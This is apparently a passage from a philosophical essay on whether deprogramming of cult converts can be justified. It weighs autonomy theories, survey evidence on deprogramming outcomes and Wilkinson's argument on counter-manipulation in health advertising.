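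Shapiro argued in *Of Robots, Persons, and the Protection of Religious Beliefs* (1983) that even a believer who has undergone coercive persuasion need not be a helpless robot. He holds his beliefs, gives reasons for them and organises his life around them, and others have to respect him as the person he is now, however he came to believe. The brainwashing theory reflects the opposite attitude. According to Davis in *Joining a 'cult'*, it justifies coercion by treating the convert as almost literally "not there".

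The disagreement is partly about why anyone should respect a person's choice. One possible reason is that the choice reflects her values well. On that view, a choice based on lies deserves less respect, and premise 2 looks plausible. Another possible reason is that she has authority over her own life. She keeps that authority even when she chooses badly or for confused reasons, just as a voter keeps her vote after believing a false advertisement. Shapiro's objection relies on this second reason.

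Delgado wrote the 1984 article to defend deprogramming and answer its critics, Shapiro in particular. According to the abstract, his justification covers members who are "unable to comprehend or surmount" the coercion and deception that led to their commitment. A member could meet this condition and still be intelligent, sincere and plainly a person.

That reply is reasonable for a member who can't understand what happened, but the word "surmount" is harder to apply. If surmounting the influence means being able to consider leaving, many members have done so, including some who stay. If it means leaving, everyone who stays is incapable by definition, and no convert could show that she had made up her own mind.

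In the article on slavery, Delgado gives another reason not to defer to a contented member. Under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, it makes no difference whether a slave praises his enslavement or even agreed to it at the start. Delgado presents this as an advantage, because nobody then has to decide whether the convert joined voluntarily. But it also means the argument can't support premise 2, because if a group really holds people in servitude, the law should free them whether or not they were manipulated into joining. Abolition also gives the slave the power to leave, but it doesn't authorise anyone to work on his opinions to make him want to.

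### A convert who knows the facts

Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a desire a person's own, which are easiest to compare on a single case. Ruth is 21 when two friendly strangers invite her to dinner and tell her, falsely, that they have no religious connection. She learns that they belong to a church only after two weeks on their farm, when she already likes them and half believes what they teach. Two years later, she knows that the recruiters lied and that she would have refused the invitation if they hadn't. She has read former members' complaints and knows where the church's money goes. She can describe the life she would have outside, but she wants to stay.

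Ruth would not be in the church without the lie, but that alone can't discredit her choice. A man whose friends trick him into a blind date may marry the woman he meets. The trick helped cause the marriage, but nobody thinks it gives his parents a say in whether he stays married.

On a structural account, whether Ruth's desire is her own depends on how her desires fit together now. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), observed that people have desires about their own desires. When an addict who hates his craving takes the drug, a force he doesn't identify with moves him, whereas an addict who is glad of his craving acts on a desire he has made his own. Ruth wants to stay and is content to want it, so on this account her desire is her own. Frankfurt thought it irrelevant how a person had come to endorse a desire. The standard objection is that a skilled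 enough manipulator could instil the endorsement along with the desire, and Frankfurt accepted that the manipulated person could still be acting freely.

Gerald Dworkin did not go that far. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he required that people reflect on their desires with "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted the reflection itself. His examples of subverting influences include hypnotic suggestion and coercive persuasion. Ruth meets this requirement if the recruiters' lie was the only manipulation, because she has since discovered it and thought about it, but not if the group has spent two years shaping how she thinks about such things. Under Dworkin's theory, autonomy therefore depends both on whether a person now endorses her desires and on how she came to endorse them.

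Alfred Mele argued that whether a person's values are autonomous depends partly on how she acquired them. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed herself over many years. Beth is just as talented but more relaxed, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her work as fully as Ann does, so on a purely structural account there is no difference between them. Mele held that Beth's new values are not autonomously hers, because the process bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values that she is practically unable to give up. If the farm bypassed Ruth's capacities in the same way, and she could not now give up her devotion, it isn't autonomous. If she was won over through conversation and affection, or could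 still change her mind, Mele's reason for doubting Beth's autonomy doesn't apply to her.

John Christman's test is how the person responds, or would respond, to that history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) he asked whether she would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had paid attention to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected, without distortion, on how she came to have it. The two versions give different results in Ruth's case. At 21 she would have resisted, since she would have turned down the dinner, but at 23 she knows about the lie and doesn't feel alienated from the life it led to.

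The later version seems better, because if the earlier self always had a veto, nobody could autonomously change her mind about anything important. Parents often argued that the child they knew would have been horrified by the convert, and they were often right. But many people at 21 would be horrified by some part of their lives at 40.

A capacity test is simpler than any of these. The doctor or judge asks whether the person can make this decision now, and ignores both the content of the decision and the origin of her values. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she can't. Ruth passes easily. Two young members of a celibate Christian commune, who had escaped from long deprogramming attempts and gone back, apparently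 would too. Ungerleider and Wellisch tested them and found a strong need to depend on others, but also superior scores for comprehension and judgment. *Joining a 'cult'* reports their conclusion that both could make informed decisions and were "in no way legally mentally incompetent".

It is easy to draft a capacity test that isn't neutral. The New York legislature twice passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, that would have let courts put certain converts under another person's legal control. One condition was that the convert's judgment had become so impaired that he was "unable to understand the need for such care". A convert could meet that condition just by sincerely denying that he needed a guardian.

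### Where the verdicts part

Most of the accounts imply that Ruth's choice, as described, is hers. They give different answers when the details change. Suppose she is sincerely glad to be there, but the group has taught her to treat any doubt about how she joined as the voice of Satan, and she cuts off such thoughts as soon as they begin. Or suppose she stays only because she dreads being alone, and wishes she could stop wanting to stay.

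| Is the choice to stay Ruth's own? | She has thought it over freely | She is glad to stay but cuts off all doubts | She stays from dread and wishes she didn't want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dworkin | Yes | No | No |
| Mele | Yes, unless the group bypassed her judgment and she can't give the desire up | No, if the teaching bypassed her judgment and she can't give the desire up | Depends on how she acquired the dread and whether she can overcome it |
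| Christman (2009) | Yes | Only if she would accept it after reflecting freely | No |
| Capacity test | Yes | Yes, if she can still weigh reasons for leaving | Yes |

If Ruth stays out of dread, she already wants to be rid of the desire to stay, so a counsellor can simply offer to help. Nobody has to override her, and the corrective argument is unnecessary. Deprogrammers were mostly thinking of someone who cuts off her doubts, and the accounts disagree most about her. Frankfurt's verdict on her looks too generous, because her contentment depends on never examining it. But a history-based test can easily become too strict. Parents teach children a religion long before the children can evaluate it, and some teach them that doubt is sinful. If that were enough to disqualify a belief, many ordinary believers would not own their faith either.

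Christman's later test handles both problems fairly well, since a childhood faith passes if the adult can look at where it came from and still keep it. But the test is awkward for a deprogrammer, because it depends on what Ruth herself would think after reflecting freely, and an outsider who hasn't seen her reflect can only guess. The natural way to find out is to give her time, privacy and information, and then ask her.

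### Reprogrammed minds and everyday manipulation

Beth's overnight transformation is typical of the examples in philosophical writing on free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, in which someone replaces all or most of a person's mental states at once, by magic, brain surgery or total indoctrination. Philosophers use such cases to argue that nobody is free if the laws of nature determine everything. According to the argument, most people think the victim of global manipulation lacks free will, and someone whose every thought has causes outside her control is in a relevantly similar position.

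Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips, flattery, nagging, peer pressure and exaggeration. The encyclopedia notes that few philosophers have examined whether it might do on a small scale what global manipulation does completely. Assuming without argument that it does would be a mistake, for at least three reasons.

Global manipulation leaves the victim with no values of her own by which to judge the change. Beth can't judge for herself whether her new devotion to work suits her, because the brainwashers also replaced the values she would use to decide. Ruth still has most of the values and attachments she had when she came to the farm. She may care about honesty and love her sister, and if she comes to think the church is dishonest or is hurting her sister, those commitments give her grounds to reject it.

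Ordinary manipulation also usually works through a person's reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulated people keep their capacity to respond to reasons, and that the manipulator exploits this capacity. When Molko's recruiters told him that important information was coming later in the week, they counted on him to reason that it would be silly to leave before hearing it. They wronged someone who could reason, and their tactic depended on that ability.

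Finally, the victim can often undo the effects of manipulation. Robert Noggle, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, either by tricking her into a faulty belief or emotion or by pressuring her into acting against her better judgment. A person who discovers a trick can correct the mistake, but a person who knows her friends are making her feel guilty may still give in. So knowing about the lie lets Ruth correct the mistake it caused, but doesn't free her from any guilt or fear that the group still uses to hold her.

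The corrective argument is often persuasive because it conflates global and everyday manipulation. The psychiatrist John Clark claimed that an "imposed" personality had displaced the convert's original one, which would be global manipulation. If this were true of a convert, premise 2 would be quite plausible for her. But converts who passed university courses and held ordinary jobs had evidently not had their minds replaced. The evidence for everyday manipulation is much better, since recruiters in northern California did lie to people and pressure them. However, a deprogrammer who relies on this evidence can't also rely on intuitions about Beth. He needs a separate argument that everyday manipulation deprives a later choice of its claim to respect.

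There is no sharp boundary between the two. Years of ordinary pressure from everyone a person knows, with no outside contact, could change most of what she values. This may have been happening to the long-term commune members Benjamin Zablocki studied, and premise 2 becomes more plausible the more a person's values have changed in this way. It is least plausible for recent recruits such as Molko, whose families usually wanted to act quickly.

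### Buss on manipulation and autonomy

Sarah Buss, in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), argues that manipulation and autonomy are less opposed than most people suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her argument in two parts. First, manipulation leaves the victim able to choose, and usually depends on that ability, since the manipulator wants the victim to choose something. Second, an autonomous person would not always reject manipulative influence. Buss considers manipulation and deception common in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romance, in which people conceal their faults, feign indifference and deliberately act charming, and two people who fell in love this way may have no wish to undo it.

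If Buss is right, premise 2 fails for ordinary manipulation, because manipulated people can still govern their own lives. Her opponents can reply by defining autonomy so that false beliefs and strong pressure reduce it. A traveller who asks the way to the station and gets a false answer still chooses which road to take, but he won't reach the station, so he seems to have less control over his life. Her opponents can also reply that the manipulation in romance isn't the wrongful kind, so people welcoming it proves little about other kinds.

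The reply about false beliefs is convincing, and it explains what was wrong with Ruth's first fortnight. She wanted an evening with some friendly people and no religion, and the recruiters used that choice to get her something else. But the reply explains much less about her second year. By then she has no relevant false belief about how she joined, just as the traveller has no false belief once somebody shows him a map. A critic who says she still lacks autonomy would need to point to something affecting her now, such as a threat, a continuing lie or a fear that the group keeps alive.

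Buss's argument also separates whether a recruit was wronged from whether she still has the standing to make her own choices, two judgments that deprogrammers tended to merge. Buss accepts that manipulation can be wrong, but argues that when it is, this has relatively little to do with autonomy. The recruiters can therefore have seriously wronged Ruth, and may owe her an apology or her money back, even if she still has the standing to decide where she lives.

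### From a defective choice to someone else's decision

Even if all these doubts are mistaken and Ruth's choice to stay is defective, it doesn't follow that anyone else may make the choice for her. Contract law separates the question of whether a choice is defective from the question of who may undo it. If a dealer lies about a car's mileage, the contract is usually voidable, which means that the buyer can cancel the sale when he finds out or keep the car. That decision belongs to the buyer, so his brother can't return the car on the grounds that the buyer should be angrier about the lie. If the buyer knows the truth and keeps driving the car, a court may well conclude that he has accepted the sale.

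The first judge in Molko and Leal's lawsuit reasoned somewhat like this. According to Robbins, the Superior Court in San Francisco found that, despite the initial deception, their long involvement afterwards was essentially voluntary. The California Supreme Court later sent the question to trial. By then Molko and Leal were themselves asking for a remedy, so neither court had to decide whether someone else could have cancelled their membership while they still wanted to keep it.

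When someone loses the capacity to make a decision, it sometimes passes to another person. Doctors may treat a man who is delirious with fever without his consent, but they have to act in his interests, and the decision returns to him when the fever breaks. They also need evidence of the delirium other than his refusal of treatment. Someone who claims the same authority over a convert should have to show that the convert is similarly incapacitated now, and evidence that recruiters lied two years ago doesn't establish that.

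Many of the possible remedies Delgado lists in the slavery article leave the decision with the convert. He suggests compelling groups to disclose who they are, requiring a "cooling off" period, educating the public and setting up procedures for members to request rescue. These fit the problem he describes. If recruits lack knowledge while they have capacity, the obvious remedy is to inform them earlier, and if pressure reduces their capacity, time away from the pressure should help restore it. Only conservatorship, in which a court puts an adult under another person's legal control, gives the decision to someone else. To justify that for Ruth, Delgado would have to show that she can't decide even with the facts and time to consider them, and she has already had both for two years.

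## Whether deprogramming restored converts' own choice or replaced it

Suppose Ruth really can't decide for herself whether to stay in the church. Her parents would still need premise 3, that an intervention will restore her power to choose. Deprogrammers usually assumed that a convert who left the group had recovered this power. But a convert might leave because she had thought the matter over or because she had given in to new pressure, and an outsider could easily mistake one for the other.

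### What there was to restore

Anyone who claims to restore Ruth's choice needs a baseline, meaning a state of her beliefs or preferences, to judge whether an influence has moved her away from that state or back to it. Deprogrammers seldom said which state they meant, and their language fits at least four.

The simplest baseline is Ruth as she was at 21, on the day before the dinner. John Clark's "original" personality was a baseline of this kind. So was the conventional career path to which, according to the sociologists Anson Shupe and David Bromley, parents hired deprogrammers to return their children (quoted in Kent and Szimhart). Success is then easy to check, because it depends only on whether Ruth goes back to her old plans and opinions. But by this standard the deprogramming fails if she hears every objection to the church, considers them carefully and stays, and it works if she goes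 home because she is too tired to argue. Those results fit poorly with an argument about her own power to choose. Most people also change between 21 and 23, and the younger Ruth had never considered whether to belong to this church.

A defender could allow for normal change by asking what Ruth would be like at 23 if she had never met the recruiters. Courts make a similar comparison when they award an injured man the wages he would have earned. This works fairly well for money, but nobody can observe how Ruth would have lived. She might have become a teacher, or she might have joined a different church a month later. Her parents would probably imagine the life they had hoped for. Under this test, a considered decision to stay still counts as a failure, because Ruth would not belong to the church if she had never met the recruiters.

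Richard Delgado's complaint that recruits lacked knowledge suggests a third baseline, which is Ruth as she would be with full information. By that standard, the intervention succeeds if she learns what the recruiters hid and then decides, whether she stays or leaves. However, the deprogrammer chooses the information. He will tell her about the leader's wealth and the contradictions in the doctrine, but he has little reason to mention contented members or her right to sue him. She may also be unable to use the facts she is given, for instance if she hears them at four in the morning on the third day of an argument.

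The remaining baseline is Ruth's ability to understand the facts, weigh them and reach a decision. Many deprogrammers said that they wanted to restore critical thinking, which is much the same goal. On this baseline, deprogramming succeeds if Ruth hears everything and decides to stay, and it fails if she recants from exhaustion, even if she never goes back. "Restore" may be slightly the wrong word, since some people have never examined a religious belief and would be gaining a new ability, but that is little reason not to help them.

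Premise 3 needs this last baseline and enough information to deliberate about. Deprogrammers generally worked to a different baseline. Shupe and colleagues describe families using guardianship laws to hold converts until they recanted, and Ted Patrick told one captive that he could stay for three or four months, which makes sense only if Patrick was waiting for a particular answer. Anthony proposed voluntary, "nonideological" counselling about the new religions and members' own motives for joining them, which is closer to the stated aim. A counsellor working on those terms could regard a decision to stay in the religion as a good result.

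### The methods on each side

Critics noticed early on that deprogramming closely resembled the treatment it was supposed to rescue people from. Dubrow-Eichel, the psychologist who observed a deprogramming of a Hare Krishna devotee, had spent a week at a Unification Church seminary in Barrytown, New York, in 1975. Recruits had no newspapers, radio or television. They slept little, and leaders told them to take every question to two assigned "buddies". Within two days he was doubting beliefs he had held since he was thirteen. When he insisted on leaving, members said they would call a taxi but didn't. He called one himself, but his backpack went missing until he threatened to sue.

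Deprogrammers isolated converts at least as thoroughly as the groups did, by locking the doors and removing the telephones. They too cut down on sleep, and they took turns arguing. According to Shupe and colleagues, they also mixed crude abuse of the group and its leaders with Bible readings, a mixture the sociologists compare to the alternating threats and prayers of a seventeenth-century exorcism rite. The clearest difference between the two sides counts against the deprogrammers, because Dubrow-Eichel left by taxi at the end of the week, whereas a convert behind nailed windows could leave only when the captors were satisfied.

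The resemblance between deprogramming and conversion is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the theory of mind control. If mind control requires physical confinement, a forcible deprogramming could qualify and a weekend workshop could not. If it doesn't, as Margaret Singer held, both could qualify. Either way, a deprogrammer who uses the theory to discredit a conversion also casts doubt on the renunciation he obtains. He can reply that people can still judge for themselves under such pressure, but then the conversion, like the renunciation, may have been genuine.

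If deprogramming did work by overpowering converts' judgment, the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson would class it as substitution, which replaces one manipulator's influence with another's, rather than de-manipulation, which leaves the person manipulated by nobody.

One defence of deprogramming was that it had to use methods similar to those used to convert the person. In the reasoning that Kent and Szimhart quote from a 1984 article by Coulter, a "barrage of experiences and indoctrination" has closed the convert's mind to criticism, and only a similar barrage of new information can open it. A surgeon may likewise have to break a badly healed bone again to set it, but can check with an X-ray that the bone is straight. A deprogrammer would need a comparable test of whether a mind is open, and the convert's agreement with him can't serve as that test.

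A better defence is that deprogrammers supplied facts that the groups had withheld. David Molko's recruiters lied to him about having a religious connection, so he couldn't take that connection into account. A convert who hears an unwelcome fact can still reject it, or check it later. Deprogrammers and recruiters differ in this respect, even when some of their other methods match. Dubrow-Eichel's own escape is an example. Smoking was forbidden at Barrytown, and when he sneaked out for a cigarette he met other recruits doing the same. Five of them began meeting secretly at night to compare their doubts. Once they had other people to talk to, they resisted the pressure, and as far as he knows none of them joined.

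This defence justifies telling converts the facts, but not keeping them awake, since exhaustion makes facts harder to weigh. It also covers only part of what deprogrammers said. Their ally William West described the method as a "shocking presentation of alternative interpretations", according to Shupe and colleagues. Whether chanting is prayer or self-hypnosis, for instance, is largely a matter of interpretation, and a devotee who chants every day may have thought about it more than the deprogrammer. And a convert like Ruth already knows the facts her recruiters hid.

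The comparison is also unfair to the milder cases. Kent and Szimhart maintain that deprogrammers preferred dialogue whenever they could get it, and that some exhausted members caught up on their rest. Dubrow-Eichel taped the deprogramming of a 22-year-old he calls Ken, who had been a devotee for three years. The team told Ken a good deal about themselves, and Dubrow-Eichel was surprised at how rarely they confronted him. Even so, he suspected that the team leader was offering Ken a closer friendship as a reward for cooperating, which resembles the recruiters' calculated affection. But Ken agreed to stay and listen after the first confrontation in the car, so his renunciation is better evidence of a restored choice than one that a captor extracts by holding someone down.

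### How many went back

Bromley made the largest count of outcomes, using press reports and organisations' internal documents to trace 397 forcible deprogrammings of Unification Church members between January 1973 and July 1986. About 60 percent of these members left the church, and the rest went back.

Michael Langone, a psychologist and critic of these groups, got a similar result by surveying parents. In 1982 he printed a questionnaire in a newspaper about cults that went to some 1,500 parents of converts, and 94 replied. Deprogrammers had abducted 62 of their children and worked on them for an average of eight and a half days. Thirty-nine left their groups and 23 (37 percent) returned, although 6 of those 23 later left on their own. In an informal tally in Montreal, 8 of 23 deprogrammed converts had gone back. Deprogrammers themselves claimed success rates of 75 to 85 percent. Langone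 gave such claims some weight when he estimated that a quarter to a third usually return, a figure Kent and Szimhart repeat.

All these figures count leaving as success, which is the wrong measure for premise 3. Some people who left may simply have given in, and some who went back may have listened carefully and disagreed. In Langone's survey, most parents who explained a failure blamed the deprogrammers, for example for poor security or for handling psychiatric problems badly. Some converts only pretended to change their minds. In an encyclopedia article, Shupe (2005) says captives could fairly easily keep up the pretence until the counselling seemed to be over and then run back to the group.

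The figures are weak evidence even that deprogramming caused people to leave, because nobody compared the captives with similar members whom deprogrammers had left alone. In Eileen Barker's British study, about six in ten people who joined the Unification Church had left within two years. Suppose deprogrammers seize 100 recent members and 60 leave. If about 60 would have left within two years without any intervention, the deprogrammers may mostly have changed when people left. Leaving sooner could still matter a good deal to a family, but it doesn't show that members had to be held captive in order to leave.

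Who gets deprogrammed also affects the result. According to Shupe, Bromley found that most of the successes involved people who had only just joined or were already starting to drift away. A deprogrammer who picks such people will have a good record whatever he does. If parents instead saved deprogramming for the most committed members, a 60 percent exit rate would be rather impressive, but Bromley's finding makes this less likely for the Unification Church. Length of membership also mattered in Langone's sample, where the children who were out had spent an average of 28 months in their groups and those still in had spent 82.

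### How former members described it

Researchers also asked former members what they now thought of their time in the group. The answers varied with how they had left.

Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God without deprogramming. He recruited them through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the northeastern United States and through word of mouth. Asked to pick a description of how they felt, 67 percent chose "wiser for the experience", 9 percent chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7 percent chose "angry". Ninety-one percent considered their participation entirely voluntary.

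Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed former Unification Church members and found that those who had more contact with the anti-cult movement held more negative attitudes. Lewis's *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience* (1986) reports the same correlation, which he calls high, among 154 former members of various controversial groups. For *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), Marc Galanter, the psychiatrist who had tested recruits at workshops, followed up 66 people who had left the church an average of 3.8 years earlier. Most still felt a notable loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative and had themselves coerced other members into leaving.

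On one reading, deprogrammers taught people to see their past as mind control. This would count against premise 3, because the former member would have exchanged the group's account of her life for the deprogrammer's. It would also weaken the case for premise 1, which relied heavily on testimony from deprogrammed members. Solomon thought the anti-cult movement served as a reference group for former members, who came to share its attitudes whether they had sought it out or met it through deprogramming.

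Langone offered two other explanations for the correlation. People who already resented their group may have been more likely to seek out its critics, while people with fond memories stayed away. The critics may also have told former members things that were true. A woman who learns that her husband lied to her for years will describe the marriage more harshly than before, and her new account may be more accurate. In 1995, an English judge hearing a custody case about the Children of God had to weigh testimony from a former member who was now campaigning against the group. He had no doubt that she made it sound as bad as she could, but after allowing for that, he still found that what had happened to her there was terrible.

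I don't think these surveys can separate the three explanations, because nobody assigned converts to a way of leaving. Galanter's result fits Solomon's reading somewhat better than the idea that critics attracted people who were already bitter, since people seldom choose to be deprogrammed by force. But it doesn't rule out selection, because parents may have been more willing to hire a deprogrammer when a group was treating their child badly. In Ungerleider and Wellisch's sample, members and former members with different histories of deprogramming also differed in how long they had belonged and whether their parents' marriages had lasted.

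Wright's study has its own problems, since people with painful memories may not answer a poster and a person can feel both duped and wiser. At least two former members also told Dubrow-Eichel that, while they still belonged, their leaders had told them to give dishonest answers to a sociologist's advertisement for former members, though he doesn't say whose study it was. The British sociologist James Beckford, who interviewed 26 former Unification Church members, mostly in Britain, found that people who left unaided were less hostile than deprogrammed ones but more ambivalent. Many described months of confusion, shame and listlessness, and nearly all had troubling after-effects such as nightmares. So deprogrammers can't have invented all the distress that former members reported.

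### Conway and Siegelman's survey

The best-known evidence in favour of deprogramming came from the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman (1982), who surveyed more than 400 former members of 48 groups. Those who had been deprogrammed reported an average recovery time of 14 months, compared with 24 months for the others, and less than half as many long-term effects. According to Kent and Szimhart, parents took this as scientific proof that deprogramming worked, even when it involved some force. Conway and Siegelman also concluded that the more hours a week people had spent on ritual and indoctrination, the more lasting harm they suffered.

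*The Conway and Siegelman claims against religious cults* (Kilbourne, 1983) reanalysed these data and disputed the conclusions. *Kilbourne on Conway and Siegelman* (Maher and Langone, 1985) attacked Kilbourne's statistics, and he replied in 1986. *The Conway-Siegelman data on religious cults* (Kirkpatrick, 1988) then reassessed Kilbourne's analysis.

Reanalysis couldn't fix the comparison between people who had and hadn't been deprogrammed, because the survey included only former members. If deprogrammers abducted 100 converts and 37 returned to their groups, the same rate as in Langone's sample, those 37 wouldn't be surveyed unless they later left. The survey would therefore largely miss the people whom deprogramming angered or hurt most. It would mostly compare the 63 who accepted deprogramming with everyone who left unaided.

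The deprogrammed respondents also had families who were determined to get them back and could afford a deprogrammer. Such families could presumably pay for a rehabilitation centre and offer a home afterwards, which alone might explain some of the ten months. The sample wasn't typical of former members either. In it, 44 percent came from the Unification Church and about 70 percent had been deprogrammed, compared with 5 and 13 percent in Langone's later survey of 301 former members of 101 groups.

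Even a fair comparison of recovery times would not show whether premise 3 is true. A person may feel better sooner if someone replaces one firm set of beliefs with another than if she works out for herself what to keep from her years in a group.

### Thanks after the event

Many people thanked their deprogrammers. Late one night during his deprogramming, Ken wept, thanked his mother for arranging it and apologised to her. Wes Lockwood, who had put his arms through a window trying to get away, later testified for his captors' side. A person seems the best judge of whether deprogramming restored her ability to think for herself.

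A former convert's thanks to her deprogrammer are evidence that he restored her judgment only if she would be more likely to thank him for that than for replacing her beliefs with his own. Suppose that nine in ten people whose judgment has returned thank the deprogrammer, and that nine in ten of those he has merely won over to his own view do too. An observer then can't tell from her thanks which has happened. Converts are often grateful to their recruiters too, for freeing them from an empty life, but deprogrammers gave that gratitude no weight.

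Linda Epstein's case shows how little such a statement can settle. In March 1975 Patrick and his associates deprogrammed Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee, in a Toronto hotel room. Canadian newspapers reported that after three nights she signed a prepared statement saying that the movement's leaders had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents on their orders. It also said that if the movement ever got her back, the authorities should remove her, "regardless of what I may say or do at the time", because she would not be acting of her own free will. She returned to the movement in December. She swore that she had done so by choice and had signed the statement under duress, and said that she had never been happy at home.

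Epstein made both declarations, each while she was with the side that wanted to hear it. The statement she signed in March was also meant to deny her any say later. People sometimes bind themselves like this for good reasons, as when a patient with recurring psychosis asks doctors in advance to ignore her refusals during the next episode. But that patient writes her instructions when she is well and under no pressure, and three nights with deprogrammers in a hotel room fall well short of those conditions.

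A former member's approval of her deprogramming is better evidence when the deprogrammer has less influence over it. Her approval deserves considerable weight if she has lived for some years away from both the group and its opponents, has friends on each side and knows she could go back. It still isn't conclusive, because beliefs can long outlast the pressure that produced them, as deprogrammers themselves said of conversion.

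Something a convert said before the intervention would be better evidence still. Singer reported that many of her patients, most of whom had been through deprogramming, said that while in the group they had hoped to be deprogrammed and had felt powerless to leave. But they told her this afterwards, when the deprogramming might have influenced their memories. A letter that a convert wrote from inside the group, asking her sister for help, would not have that weakness. But her family would then know that she wanted to leave, and would have no need to override her choice.

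## Whether manipulation may be used against manipulation

Suppose Ruth's brother wants her to meet a former member of her church and expects her to refuse. He tells her falsely that their mother is seriously ill. When she comes home, the former member is at the dinner table, and the family makes sure she sees how much her absence has hurt them. Ruth can leave whenever she likes, but her brother has lied to her and used her guilt, much as her recruiters did. He needs premise 4, that restoring her power to choose justifies means that would otherwise wrong her. That premise should be easier to defend for a trick like this than for physical confinement.

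The most careful defence of such methods comes from public health. In *Counter-Manipulation and Health Promotion*, Wilkinson (2016) asks whether health agencies may use manipulative advertising to counter the effects of manipulative commercial advertising. The article appeared in *Public Health Ethics* in 2017, and he made the same argument more briefly in an essay, *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* He doesn't discuss converts, and his argument applies less well to them than to smokers.

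### The wilting cigarette

California's Department of Health Services once paid for an advertisement in which a glamorous man at a black-tie party lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The cigarette wilts, and she looks horrified, then resigned, and walks away. The same thing happens to other men. A voice says that medical researchers now believe cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence, and asks whether viewers still think cigarettes are sexy.

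Wilkinson thinks even a viewer who isn't a purist could call the advertisement manipulative. It plays on a widespread male fear, shows men who are remarkably young to be victims, and blurs the difference between being a leading cause of impotence and being likely to cause it. An activity can be the leading cause of a condition even if most people who do it are unaffected.

Doctors once debated whether they were allowed to exaggerate a treatment's chances of success so that patients would agree to it. The modern view is that they are not, mainly because patients are entitled to autonomy. Wilkinson focuses on independence, which a manipulated patient loses to the doctor even if the doctor means well.

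But smokers were not independent to begin with, because tobacco companies had spent years making cigarettes look manly and sexy. Wilkinson contrasts the California advertisement with an imaginary campaign for breast screening that uses sentimental appeals to family, maternal guilt and selective evidence. As far as he knows, nobody has successfully manipulated women into avoiding screening. The screening campaign would therefore introduce manipulation into a decision that had been free of it, whereas the anti-smoking advertisement counters existing manipulation.

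Whether Ruth is more like the smokers or the women depends on what the church is doing to her now. Her recruiters lied two years ago, and she has since found out and thought about it. If the church now does no more than preach to her, her brother's position is like that of the screening campaign. If it keeps training her to cut off every doubt, he can at least say that he is countering ongoing manipulation.

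### Ending up free of both influences

Wilkinson's first defence is de-manipulation, which he suggests could happen in several ways. The wilting cigarette might jolt a smoker into realising that there is another side to the story, so that he thinks for himself. He might decide that the tobacco companies and the government are both distorting things, and believe neither. Conflicting messages might make him wary and so harder to manipulate. Or he might get so tired of the subject that he stops listening to anyone.

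He regains his independence in all these cases, but he clearly reasons better only in the first. A smoker who disbelieves everyone may also dismiss the accurate warning that smoking causes lung cancer. If Ruth discovers her brother's lie and concludes that her church and her family are equally dishonest, she may be free of both but still have nobody she trusts to tell her the facts. According to premise 3, she would gain the power to choose, which takes more than independence.

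When de-manipulation leads to better reasoning, it supports the corrective argument, but honest methods might have the same effect. Counter-advertising often relies on inoculation theory, the idea that people resist manipulation better after exposure to weakened forms of it. *The effect of a brief intervention video on gambling advertising resistance* describes the American "Truth" campaign, which used tobacco advertisements to show how the industry targeted the young. It credits the campaign with helping to reduce youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. It also mentions an advertisement about alcohol sponsorship in sport that taught Australian rugby league fans more about alcohol's harms and led them to intend to drink less.

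Media literacy lessons, which teach people to examine advertising critically, have slightly increased people's resistance to marketing, according to *Can counter-advertising diminish persuasive effects of conventional and pseudo-healthy unhealthy food product advertising on parents?* In one trial, such lessons made adults better at judging the motives of soft-drink advertisers and noticing what health information was missing.

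These effects are modest, and a person can see through an advertisement and still want the product. But the effects show that people can learn how advertisers influence them without being frightened or deceived. An agency that prefers the manipulative version would need evidence that it works where the honest version fails. Honest methods can work for converts too, since the Barrytown recruits who compared their doubts at night didn't have to trick one another.

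### Breaking the tie

Wilkinson's second defence covers the less hopeful case. Suppose the advertisement doesn't make the smoker think at all, and he throws away his cigarettes in terror because he is now convinced that smoking will make him impotent. The agency has substituted its own influence for the tobacco company's. The argument for allowing this has six steps:

1. Without the health campaign, the smoker is manipulated by tobacco advertising.
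2. With the campaign, he is just as manipulated, but by the health agency.
3. So as far as his autonomy is concerned, the two outcomes are tied.
4. With the campaign, he is healthier.
5. Health is good.
6. So the outcome with the campaign is better.

Wilkinson finds this powerful but "a little too quick", and attaches conditions to it.

The first condition is that de-manipulation was not an option. If the agency could have freed the smoker from both influences, that would have been better for his autonomy than either outcome in the argument. Ruth's brother has hardly met this condition if he has never simply asked her to meet the former member. Sometimes one can also act on the manipulator instead of the victim. A government can restrict cigarette advertising, and Delgado proposed making religious groups disclose who they are. *Let the Chips Fall!* (2023) defends public measures against the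 covert pressures of the market, though it accepts that some are coercive. Such measures have their own drawbacks, but they don't require anyone to manipulate the people they protect.

The agency's method must also be no worse than its opponent's. Manipulators may tell lies or half-truths, appeal to emotion, or just speak in a deeper voice, and these don't seem equally bad. Wilkinson thinks it might be bad to get people to smoke by showing them a picture of a cowboy without any words, but worse to lie about the health effects. An agency could therefore respond to the cowboy picture with another picture, but not with a lie.

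For a convert, this comparison should be with what the group is doing now. If it were with the worst thing the group ever did, a single old lie would justify any number of new ones. The brother's conduct compares badly even with the group's worst, because the recruiters falsely denied having a religious connection, whereas he made Ruth afraid for her mother.

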